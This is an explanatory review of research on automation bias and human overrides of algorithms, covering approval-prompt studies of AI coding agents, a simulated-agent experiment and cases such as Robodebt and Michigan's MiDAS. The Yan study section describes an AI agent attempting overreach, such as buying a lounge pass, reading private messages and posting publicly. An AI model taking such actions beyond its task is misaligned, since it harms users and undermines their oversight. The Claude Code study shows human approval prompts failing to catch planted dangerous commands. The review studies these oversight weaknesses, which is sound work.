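The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied over-reliance in simulated cockpits in the 1990s and called it automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), they and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some students had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These students were more likely than the others to miss events that the computer failed to announce. They also followed recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

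An approval prompt should prevent the first of these errors, because it shows a person each action whether or not the machine has detected a problem. It prevents the second only if the person reads the prompt and is willing to refuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of whether people reject dangerous commands when an AI agent asks for approval. Anthropic makes and sells the agent, Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands on a computer. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved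 it.

Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) stopped the planted dangerous command, while an automated check stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The decline isolates the effect of fatigue only if the timing of each person's command was random.

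Even at the higher detection rate, human approval takes a lot of reviewers' time when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. A reviewer who catches 17 percent of dangerous commands would spend around eight hours answering about 5,900 prompts for each dangerous command stopped, and one who catches 5 percent would spend nearly 28 hours answering 20,000.

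Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default in its product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less reason to read the prompts than an engineer who might delete her own company's database. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. In ordinary use, customers approve 97 percent of the product's prompts, though most of the actions they approve are probably harmless.

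The study tests only one form of approval, in which a person answers yes or no to each action as it comes. It doesn't test reviewers who approve a whole plan, look at related actions together, or see a prompt only when an action is risky. It is strong evidence against relying on people to approve every action, but much weaker evidence against human review in general. The published figures cover only over-reliance and don't include how often testers refused safe commands, so they can't establish whether the same rule also caused under-use.

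The fall from 17 to 5 percent in a single session fits the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited. It also supports Mitchell and colleagues' suspicion that people who approve many prompts stop reading them, which makes a record of approvals a poor reason to give an agent more autonomy.

### Rules that users write for themselves

If approving everything tires people and rules from above annoy them, an obvious remedy is to let them set their own rules, so they can forbid what worries them, permit what doesn't and save their attention for the rest. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software.

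Each participant supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's scripted tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For example, the agent tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and post publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused each action. For a second, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the user. A third wrote a policy before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

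People who wrote their own policies blocked the least overreach, about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for people who approved each action and 54 percent for people with the automated review. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the gap with per-action approval remained statistically significant, but the gap with automated review did not. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group.

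Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed each decision until the action triggered an approval prompt.

| Rule the participant had chosen | Overreach actions covered | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, users had personally approved 133. When their "ask" rules prompted them about overreach, they approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the same kinds of action in the per-action group. Some of this gap may reflect who saw the prompts, because people who chose "never" did not see them and those who remained may have been more lenient. But that can't explain the whole difference, since the policy group blocked less overreach even counting the actions its "never" rules stopped.

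The result is evidence against the assumption that user-set rules cure over-reliance. For such rules to work, people must know what they want and commit to it in advance, and most of these participants did not commit. By choosing "ask", they took on the approver's role, with the same weaknesses it has under an employer's rule. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so an organisation that surveyed them about its permission system would not have found the problem. The policies also did not reliably save time. They cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but writing the rules took up much of the time saved.

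The case for a fixed rule is clearest for private information. No task in the simulated day required it, so an employer's ban would have stopped all 70 attempts to read it without blocking any useful work. Only 10 of the 35 people in the policy group chose "never", while 23 chose "ask", and as a result 36 of the 70 attempts succeeded. For the other three kinds of action, a ban would have blocked useful work as well as overreach, and participants' own "never" rules did stop 11 necessary actions.

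People's reluctance to commit may be sensible, since they did not know what the agent would attempt and the four categories were broad. An employee might want an agent to email colleagues freely but never write to a client, which a single rule for all messages can't express. Narrower rules might have led more people to choose "allow" or "never". The wish to keep the final decision is also common outside this experiment. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults and found that they were often content for an AI to do much of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final say.

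Some of the approved overreach may also not have been a mistake. All 31 people in the policy group who received a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, and they may have been glad of it. Yan had asked participants beforehand how they wanted an assistant to handle each kind of action. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" for an action later received a prompt about it, and in 24 they approved it. Those approvals look more like over-reliance, though people may also change their minds when they see the details.

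The automated review in this experiment differed greatly from Anthropic's check because it could not block anything and sent all seven overreach actions to the user. People in that group therefore faced the same seven decisions as those who had to review every action, with eight fewer harmless prompts, and were no better at refusing the overreach. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from cutting prompts over a working day.

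Yan also added participants to the policy group after the original random assignment, which could have biased the comparison. But among the 94 people from the original sample, the gap with per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25 percentage points. A more important limitation is that the three designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

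### Careers, liability, colleagues and time

Participants in these experiments spent about 11 minutes on Yan's simulated day, about 20 on the bicycle forecasts and half an hour on the share prices, but an employee may see the same kind of prompt for years. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on security warnings, including Vance and colleagues (2018), in which people paid less attention to warnings after seeing them repeatedly. Time could also help, because staff who use a tool for months may learn which cases it gets wrong. The experiments were too short to show which effect would be stronger.

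Participants in the forecasting experiments also had little to lose. At worst they missed a small bonus, and no manager found out who had overridden the model. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) uses a mathematical model to explore what might happen if managers did find out. In the model, a worker overrides an algorithm that is more accurate than he is, because skilled workers disagree with the algorithm more often and he wants to look skilled. Letting him make small adjustments might not be enough, since he needs his disagreement to be visible.

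Liability could have the opposite effect. If a patient suffers, a doctor who followed a tool's advice can say that she followed the approved procedure, while one who rejected it may have to defend the decision alone. The same rule could therefore lead to under-use in jobs where people gain from showing independence and to over-reliance in jobs where they mainly fear blame. An experiment that pays everyone for accuracy removes both pressures.

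Laboratory experiments usually remove the influence of coworkers. Gubaydullina and colleagues seated no more than four students in the room at a time, put panels between them and watched that nobody talked. This kept each student's choice independent, but people at work talk about their tools. One coworker's story of an absurd recommendation may persuade a whole team to ignore a program, and a reviewer who expects someone else to check the file later may approve it more readily. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, found that how closely they examined an agent's work depended partly on time pressure and the consequences of a mistake. Employers control both, whatever their approval rule requires.

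## What happened when organisations changed how far staff could overrule an algorithm

When an employer changes how far staff can overrule an algorithm, researchers can compare performance before and after, or between staff who received the change and staff who didn't. These comparisons come closest to showing what a rule causes at work. However, some of the best-known studies of overrides involve no change in authority. They compare people who had the same freedom and used it differently, which helps show whether their overrides were good decisions but not what would have happened if the employer had forbidden them.

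### Machine operators

Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, followed operators of computer-controlled assembly machines through a change in their jobs. Before the change, operators ran and monitored the machines, and specialists such as engineers dealt with any problems. Afterwards, operators dealt with most problems themselves. The machines then spent less time out of action, and the improvement was greatest for those most prone to operating problems ("high-variance" systems). Operators also found the work more satisfying and felt under less pressure.

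This result fits Cherns's advice to deal with irregularities close to where they arise. However, companies that redesign a job often also give workers more training and attention, and either could reduce downtime. The machines also predate today's AI models and gave no recommendations for operators to accept or reject. The study therefore supports letting operators fix a machine's faults, but it doesn't test whether they should be able to dispute a machine's recommendations.

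### Hiring managers

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Before the test, managers chose applicants using CVs and interviews. Afterwards they also saw a score of green for high potential, yellow for moderate or red for the lowest rating. The firms encouraged managers to consider the score but let them hire whomever they preferred.

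Hoffman and colleagues measured success mainly by how long new employees stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. Employees hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer.

They then looked at managers who went against the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed 6 percent less time, compared with managers at the same location who chose from similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made the most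 should have made the best hires. The test lengthened employment by about 26 percent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent at locations one standard deviation above the average.

The main weakness in this inference is that the data recorded who was hired but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the manager would appear to have overruled the test. Locations where good applicants have better options elsewhere might also lose staff faster, which would link exceptions to short employment even if every manager followed the scores. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis on groups of applicants with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this problem is less likely, and found the same pattern.

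The researchers also compared lower-scoring applicants whom managers hired with higher-scoring ones whom the same manager passed over and hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed 14 percent longer than the red hire, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 percent longer, a difference small enough to be chance. In the six firms that measured output per hour, hires by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive, which suggests that these managers were not trading length of service for productivity.

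All this is good evidence that many of the overrides were mistakes, but weaker evidence for forbidding overrides, because no firm did so. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and would also constrain those who have useful information. They suggest that firms could instead restrict the managers who make the most exceptions, or give managers more feedback about how their hires turn out.

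### Restaurant inspectors

In an eight-week trial in early 2016, a city inspections department tried to influence which restaurants its inspectors visited by changing the lists they worked from. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) evaluated the trial in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*. Inspectors had previously chosen restaurants themselves. During the trial, they first ranked the restaurants they intended to inspect, and the city then mixed their choices with restaurants picked by two algorithms. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations. The other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. The city put each list in random order and asked inspectors to work through it from the top, but they could still skip any restaurant.

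According to a 2022 draft of the same paper, inspectors visited 58 percent of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, compared with 27 percent of those that only the machine-learning model had ranked there and 29 percent of those that only the simple average had. Yet the algorithms were better at finding violations. The city gave each violation one, two or five points according to its severity. Restaurants chosen by inspectors alone averaged 6.8 points, and those chosen by either algorithm averaged about 5 points more, equivalent to one additional serious problem such as inadequate refrigeration. The simple average did about as well as the machine-learning model, although the sample was too small to rule out a large difference.

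Inspectors most often said they skipped restaurants because the list ignored travel distance, but the researchers checked their routes and found that they had often passed over a restaurant on the algorithms' lists that was closer than the one they visited next. They also did not do significantly better at reaching overdue restaurants or those with the most serious violations. Inspectors may have been relying on rules of thumb. People involved in the trial said that inspectors expected problems at older businesses, and the restaurants inspectors prioritised were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the two algorithms' choices.

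This looks like under-use, but it isn't clear how much harm it did. Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and nobody knows what they would have found at the others. If they skipped algorithm-ranked restaurants that they correctly believed were clean, the algorithms' advantage is exaggerated. The researchers found no sign that inspectors had visited only the algorithms' highest-ranked choices, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Inspectors may also have favoured their own choices because they had just planned to visit them. No comparison group had to follow the list, so the trial can't establish whether requiring this would have worked better.

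Dislike of algorithms, the usual explanation for under-use, doesn't fit this case well. The city told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants to their lists but not that an algorithm had chosen them, and the inspectors reportedly welcomed the use of data. Staff might therefore ignore good recommendations even if they have no objection to the technology.

### Lenders and merchants

Discretion helped more in an experiment on business credit. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that lend to their business customers by letting them pay later. All subscribed to a service whose machine-learning model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Many staff had to attach the service's report to each loan approval, and their employers differed in how strictly they limited departures from it.

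At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the model's recommended limit. Moving the slider changed the credit report itself, so the adjusted loan still met the paperwork requirement. This made it easier for them to override the model. The other lenders carried on as before.

Among the lenders with the slider, the gap between the model's recommended limit and the amount they lent soon grew 18 percent more than in the comparison group. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that customers failed to pay on time fell 13 percent more than in the comparison group.

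The benefit came almost entirely from decisions about private firms that published no accounts and had no social media presence. For public companies, and for private ones with a social media account, lenders with the slider did no better than lenders without it. This fits the idea that discretion helps when people have information that the model lacks. A supplier who deals with a small customer every week may learn that the customer has just won a large order, while the model's data include only its late payments.

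When several lenders were competing for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment records, but their sales orders grew by 68 percent more than the comparison group's. These lenders may have knowingly accepted more credit risk to win business. If so, measuring only unpaid bills would have made good decisions look like mistakes. The increase is very large for a small change to a screen, though, and it covers all of each lender's customers, so it can't be traced to the ones who received more credit.

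This study used random assignment, so it is stronger evidence about the effect of changing a rule than the hiring or inspection studies. But lenders with the slider also received an email and a webinar invitation, both urging them to use what they knew about their customers. These messages may have made them think harder about each case, which would improve decisions even without the slider. The service didn't record how anyone moved the slider, so Costello and colleagues had to infer its use from the amounts lent. They also didn't register their comparisons in advance, and Costello sat on the service's advisory board. Two months is too short to know whether the large increases in credit later led to losses.

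A car-loan experiment had nearly the opposite result. *Rise of the Machines* compared loans from applications randomly assigned to either an algorithm or a lender's human underwriting process. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones.

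In the slider experiment, human judgement helped most with obscure firms, so one might expect it to help most with complex loans too. But the suppliers adjusted a model's recommendation, while the car lender compared two separate processes. The suppliers also dealt with their customers repeatedly, whereas someone who approves car loans usually has only an application to go on. The gap between the underwriters and the algorithm was wider at approval thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, so some bad loans may have come from poor incentives instead of poor judgement.

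One retail experiment helps to explain why the results differ so much. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profit on average but increased it for products in the early, growing stage of their life, so a ban based on the average would also have blocked profitable overrides. A merchant who knows the market has more to add when a product is new, because the tool has little sales history to learn from. Once a product has sold steadily for ten years, the data probably already contain most of what the merchant knows.

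At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms set most product prices, but managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments on these overrides and found that some improved the company's results and others harmed them. They could also predict which overrides were likely to be useful. A company could therefore block the kinds that usually do harm and allow the rest, although managers might use overrides differently once they know the system screens them.

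### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky had used some kind of algorithm in decisions about pretrial custody since the 1970s, and a 2011 law required judges to consider the algorithm's assessment. The algorithm estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The law made release without money bail the recommended outcome for defendants at low or moderate risk, but judges could decide otherwise.

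The rule had a large effect at first. According to The Intercept (2020), which cites research by the law professor Megan Stevenson, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Researchers who stopped collecting data a year after the law took effect would have concluded that the reform had worked.

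Many defendants can pay bail if a judge sets it, so more releases without bail don't necessarily mean more releases overall. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that the law only slightly increased the share of defendants released before trial. Missed court dates and arrests before trial also rose. Stevenson compares Kentucky before and after the law, so other changes in its courts could explain part of the later decline, though they are less likely to explain a sudden jump when the law took effect.

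Albright, an economist, used the same reform to separate the effect of an algorithm's predictions from the effect of its recommendations, which usually come together. Between 2011 and 2013, the predictions that Kentucky judges received stayed the same, but the recommendations attached to them changed. Judges became more lenient when the tool recommended leniency, which should not have happened if they were using it only for information. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to it if a released defendant committed a violent crime.

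These findings are compatible because they cover different periods. Judges responded to the recommendation early on, but less so in later years. They may have come to see it as less reliable protection from blame, or they may have trusted their own experience more, but neither study tested this. An earlier paper by Albright, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. A statewide override rate would not show this difference. It is one of the stronger arguments for limiting discretion, since defendants with the same score could otherwise be treated differently because of their race.

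Virginia tested a risk assessment for sentencing nonviolent offenders in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002, partly to send fewer low-risk people to prison. In *Roadblock to Reform*, a 2018 American Constitution Society brief, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac concluded that the reforms in Virginia and Kentucky had little or no effect on imprisonment because many judges ignored the recommendations.

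A later paper by Stevenson and Doleac, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, complicates that account. The scores led Virginia's judges to give longer sentences to people who scored high and shorter ones to people who scored low, but there was no clear fall in reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. They were consistently lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk because young people reoffend more often. Courts have long treated youth as a reason to reduce a sentence, since a 19-year-old may be less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime.

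That leniency is a mistake if the sole aim is to predict reoffending, but if sentences should also reflect blame, the judges may have been right to reject a recommendation that ignored it. Researchers who treat every departure from a risk score as an error are therefore likely to overstate under-use. Some judges may also have had no practical way to follow a recommendation against prison, because no treatment programme in their county had a free place. Garrett and Monahan surveyed Virginia's judges and, in *Judging Risk* (2020), discuss the hypothesis that judges' use of the tool depends on treatment resources.

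The Kentucky and Virginia reforms set a rigid rule requiring an assessment in every eligible case, but judges could still disregard the result. In both states, the reforms' effects weakened over time. This suggests that people can under-use a tool for years even when they are required to consult it.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Most of these studies examine whether staff rejected good recommendations. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether staff accept bad ones.

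Staff on a county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a statistical tool has shown them a risk score for each report. A fault made it show wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been and compared staff decisions on correctly and incorrectly scored cases. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

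This is direct evidence that people do not always follow what a machine tells them. It is especially relevant to rules that make overriding a tool harder than accepting it, because staff resisted the wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. They also had the caller's account and county records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the family. An employee who sees only the score could not make that comparison.

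The study is a limited test of over-reliance. It compares how staff treated two sets of cases, and staff could agree less often with wrong scores and still let many errors through. The researchers judged a score wrong if it differed from what the tool would have shown without the fault, but that corrected score was also only an estimate of the risk to the child. The county did not change the approval rule during the fault, so the results can't show whether staff would have caught more errors without the rule.

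### Recent experiments with AI advice

In a newer field experiment, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University studied loan officers who received AI recommendations. Officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the advice critically than when they were encouraged to accept it automatically. An employer can change instructions like these without changing anyone's authority. The result also suggests that the emails and webinar in the slider experiment were more important than they seemed, because telling staff to think about their own knowledge may be a large part of what makes discretion useful. The source is a university's interview with Lu about his own work, and it doesn't establish whether the officers stayed critical after months of mostly good recommendations.

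Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested a different benefit of human control. Working with a large European savings bank, they gave customers investment advice that came either from AI alone or from a human banker who had the final say over the AI's output. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse. Customers were also more likely to follow advice that a banker had worked on, especially for risky investments, and they earned more as a result.

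Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the appeal of having a person involved. Customers' willingness to follow the advice was not explained by a belief that the banker had improved it. This appeal helped customers because the advice was sound. If the AI had been wrong and the banker had approved its advice without reading it, the same appeal could have led more customers to act on the mistake. A human approval step can therefore reduce under-use among the people who receive a decision without reducing over-reliance by the person who approves it.

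Both experiments concern tools that recommend a loan decision or an investment. An AI agent may give staff many more decisions to approve and less time for each, so the results don't transfer directly. The decisions in these experiments are closer to those in the older studies of credit and hiring than to the approval prompts that software engineers see.

### What made discretion useful

People are better placed to overrule a tool if they have relevant information that it lacks. The slider helped lenders with obscure firms, and the car-parts merchants did well with new products. But having extra information isn't enough. Hiring managers met applicants, while the test relied only on a questionnaire, and inspectors had experience of their neighbourhoods, yet neither group's overrides improved the outcomes that researchers measured. Some of what a manager learns in an interview may be misleading.

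Feedback may help people learn which of their impressions to trust. The settings differ considerably in what staff could learn from their decisions.

| Setting | What staff might know that the tool did not | What they could learn from the outcome | Result of greater discretion or more overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly machines | How a particular machine behaves | Whether it runs again after a repair | Less downtime |
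| Supplier credit | Recent dealings with the customer | Whether the customer pays, usually within weeks | Fewer late payments, mainly among obscure firms |
| Hiring tests | How the applicant came across in an interview | Little, since recruiters seldom supervised the people they hired | New employees left sooner |
| Restaurant inspections | Local conditions and travel routes | Violations at restaurants they visited, but not at those they skipped | Fewer violations found |
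| Bail in Kentucky | Details of the case and the defendant | Whether released defendants offended, but not whether detained ones would have | Initial leniency faded |

Differences in feedback may explain this pattern. Operators and lenders could find out fairly soon whether they had been right, while recruiters usually couldn't. Inspectors and judges received feedback on only some of their choices. An inspector who skips a restaurant never learns that its refrigerator was broken, and so can follow a mistaken rule of thumb for years. A judge who detains a harmless defendant gets no sign of the mistake, but one who releases a dangerous defendant may read about it in the newspaper. That experience could make judges more cautious without making them better at judging risk.

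Incentives also affect overrides. A supplier has reason to avoid customers who don't pay, but may take risks to win a sale. A recruiter may prefer people with similar interests, and a judge may want to avoid blame. In these cases, better information about outcomes wouldn't necessarily improve decisions, because the person and the organisation want different things. Before restricting overrides, an employer would need to know whether staff are mistaken or are pursuing another goal, and whether the organisation should share that goal. Many people, for example, would support the leniency of Virginia's judges towards young people.

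None of these explanations has been properly tested, because the studies differ in their tools, tasks and measures as well as in information, feedback and incentives. A more convincing experiment would give all recruiters the same hiring test and the same authority to overrule it, and give a random half of them regular reports on how long their hires stayed. If the reports improved the recruiters' overrides, an employer could reduce under-use without taking away discretion. If they didn't, the argument for restricting overrides would be stronger.

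For now, the evidence supports varying discretion by type of case rather than applying one rule to everyone. The merchants, lenders and Zalando managers all made some useful overrides, and in each setting researchers could identify at least roughly where these were likely to occur. An organisation needs that information to apply the earlier formula for when discretion improves results. Most of it came from comparing past decisions with their outcomes, which an organisation cannot do if it introduces a tool with a fixed rule and keeps no record of overrides.

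## Official inquiries into over-reliance

Official inquiries can compel evidence that employers would rarely give a researcher. The Royal Commission into Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. Such records can show who set a rule and what they knew at the time. But there are few such cases, and the harm in each had several causes, so it is hard to tell how much of it the rule caused.

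None of the systems was a language model, and most applied calculations that people had written in advance. The cases are therefore evidence about rules and the people who worked under them, not about how often a current AI model would be wrong.

### Robodebt

Australia pays welfare benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. From 2004 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation report (Glenn, 2017), put the number of discrepancies at roughly 300,000 a year. Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest, because each investigation took time. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the figures still disagreed, required the employer to give more detail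 about its payments.

In 2015 the government approved a plan to review all the discrepancies since 2010. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the new process. The employer's figure was enough to raise a debt, and the person had to go online and disprove it. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the figure, the system divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period. Wherever the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money back, often with a 10 percent penalty.

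Suppose a student earns nothing and claims benefits for half the year, then gets a job and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 of income each fortnight she was on benefits, even though she truthfully declared that she earned nothing.

Officials in the department devised the scheme. The Minister for Social Services approved its development in February 2015, and a cabinet committee approved it a month later. The government expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of those savings depended on keeping people away from staff, so the department left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters and told compliance officers to direct people to the website. By late January 2017, 76 percent of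 the people subject to the online system (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the online system calculated debts and notified people of them.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that an average could not prove a debt without further evidence. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

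The method was unlawful whether officials or software applied it, so the removal of staff doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Before the online system was ready, the department spent a year investigating 100,000 discrepancies by hand with the same approach. An official who had to average the employer's figure whenever nobody replied would have produced the same false debts as the software. When the online system proved unworkable, the department hired large numbers of temporary staff, but averaging continued. The old process probably protected people because officers questioned the employer, and a rule that kept the officers but no longer had them do so would have protected very few people.

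Members of an appeals tribunal outside the department cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove them. According to the Royal Commission, the department corrected those individual cases but otherwise ignored the tribunal, so the rulings did not help people with the same kind of debt who had not appealed.

Glenn had been much less critical in April 2017. He criticised the department's letters, planning and help for vulnerable people, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department held. He noted that about 20 percent of cases ended with no debt after the department contacted the person, a similar share to that under the manual process. But staff had previously picked out the riskiest discrepancies, so a system that pursued nearly all discrepancies should have found a larger share of people who owed nothing. If the share stayed the same, one possible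 reason is that many people who owed nothing never replied and received a debt anyway.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017, and that another intentionally misled officials in a second department while they prepared the cabinet submission in 2015. The Commission cleared four other people, and did not refer the two officials for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court. It made no new recommendations because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on budget submissions and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

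### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency told the station in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) dates the wrongful accusations to between October 2013 and August 2015.

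Published error rates for MiDAS differ widely, largely because they count different things.

| Share of decisions found wrong or not upheld | Which decisions | Why it may not be the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | Fraud findings that people appealed | People who appeal are more likely to have a good case |
| 79% | Decisions not involving fraud that people appealed | The same reason, and these aren't fraud findings |
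| 47.5% | Fraud cases from 2013–2015 that the agency had reviewed by May 2017, in that year's review | The agency was judging its own work and hadn't finished |

Many accounts give 92 percent as the error rate of the unemployment agency's system. The figure comes from the state auditor's February 2016 report, which found that only 8 percent of fraud appeals ended with the finding affirmed. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports from the same audit that judges sided with the agency in only 21 percent of appeals that didn't involve fraud. The agency was losing most appeals of both kinds, so the 92 percent figure must partly reflect who appealed.

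The third figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency was re-examining about 28,000 cases and had upheld slightly more than half of the fraud determinations it had reviewed that year. At that rate, it would have reversed about 13,300 of the 28,000. Nearly half is the lowest of the three figures, but it is still a very bad result for accusations of fraud.

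Once the agency let the system issue findings unchecked, an appeal was the main way to get a person to look at a case. But the state auditor reported in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. The backlog of appeals also rose above 26,000 cases in April 2015. A right of appeal is a weak human safeguard when people first hear of the accusation after the deadline.

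The agency also profited from fines on fraud claims, so the staff who could correct MiDAS's mistakes had less reason to look for them. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the agency's contingent fund, made up mostly of these fines, grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million. MiDAS was running for only part of that time and may not account for the whole increase. The increase also doesn't prove that anyone wanted false accusations.

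The agency replied to the February audit that it generally agreed with the findings and had already begun to act on them. US Representative Sander Levin told Michigan Public (2016) that issuing fraud findings through a fully automated system had broken federal law. Claimants also sued. Northern Express describes one who was billed almost $9,000 and later exonerated.

In autumn 2015 the agency kept the software but went back to having employees check and approve the software's findings. This change could have been a useful test of the rule, but the agency's review of past cases covered only 2013 to 2015, so it can't show whether the employees caught the false accusations or mostly approved them.

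### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco International Airport. Three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The pilot at the controls was making his first visual approach in a real 777 without a glideslope (a radio signal that shows pilots the correct path down to the runway). He mismanaged the descent and accidentally deactivated the plane's automatic airspeed control. By the time the crew tried to abandon the landing, the plane could no longer climb away.

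Asiana's policy was close to a usage mandate: pilots were to use automation as much as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. In presenting its findings, the NTSB described the pilot as experienced but lacking critical flying skills, and said that more manual flying would make pilots better able to cope. Fitts's report and Bainbridge had warned about this loss of skill.

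The crew trusted a function that was no longer working, a mistake similar to the students' in the automation-bias experiments. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", Aerospace News reported.

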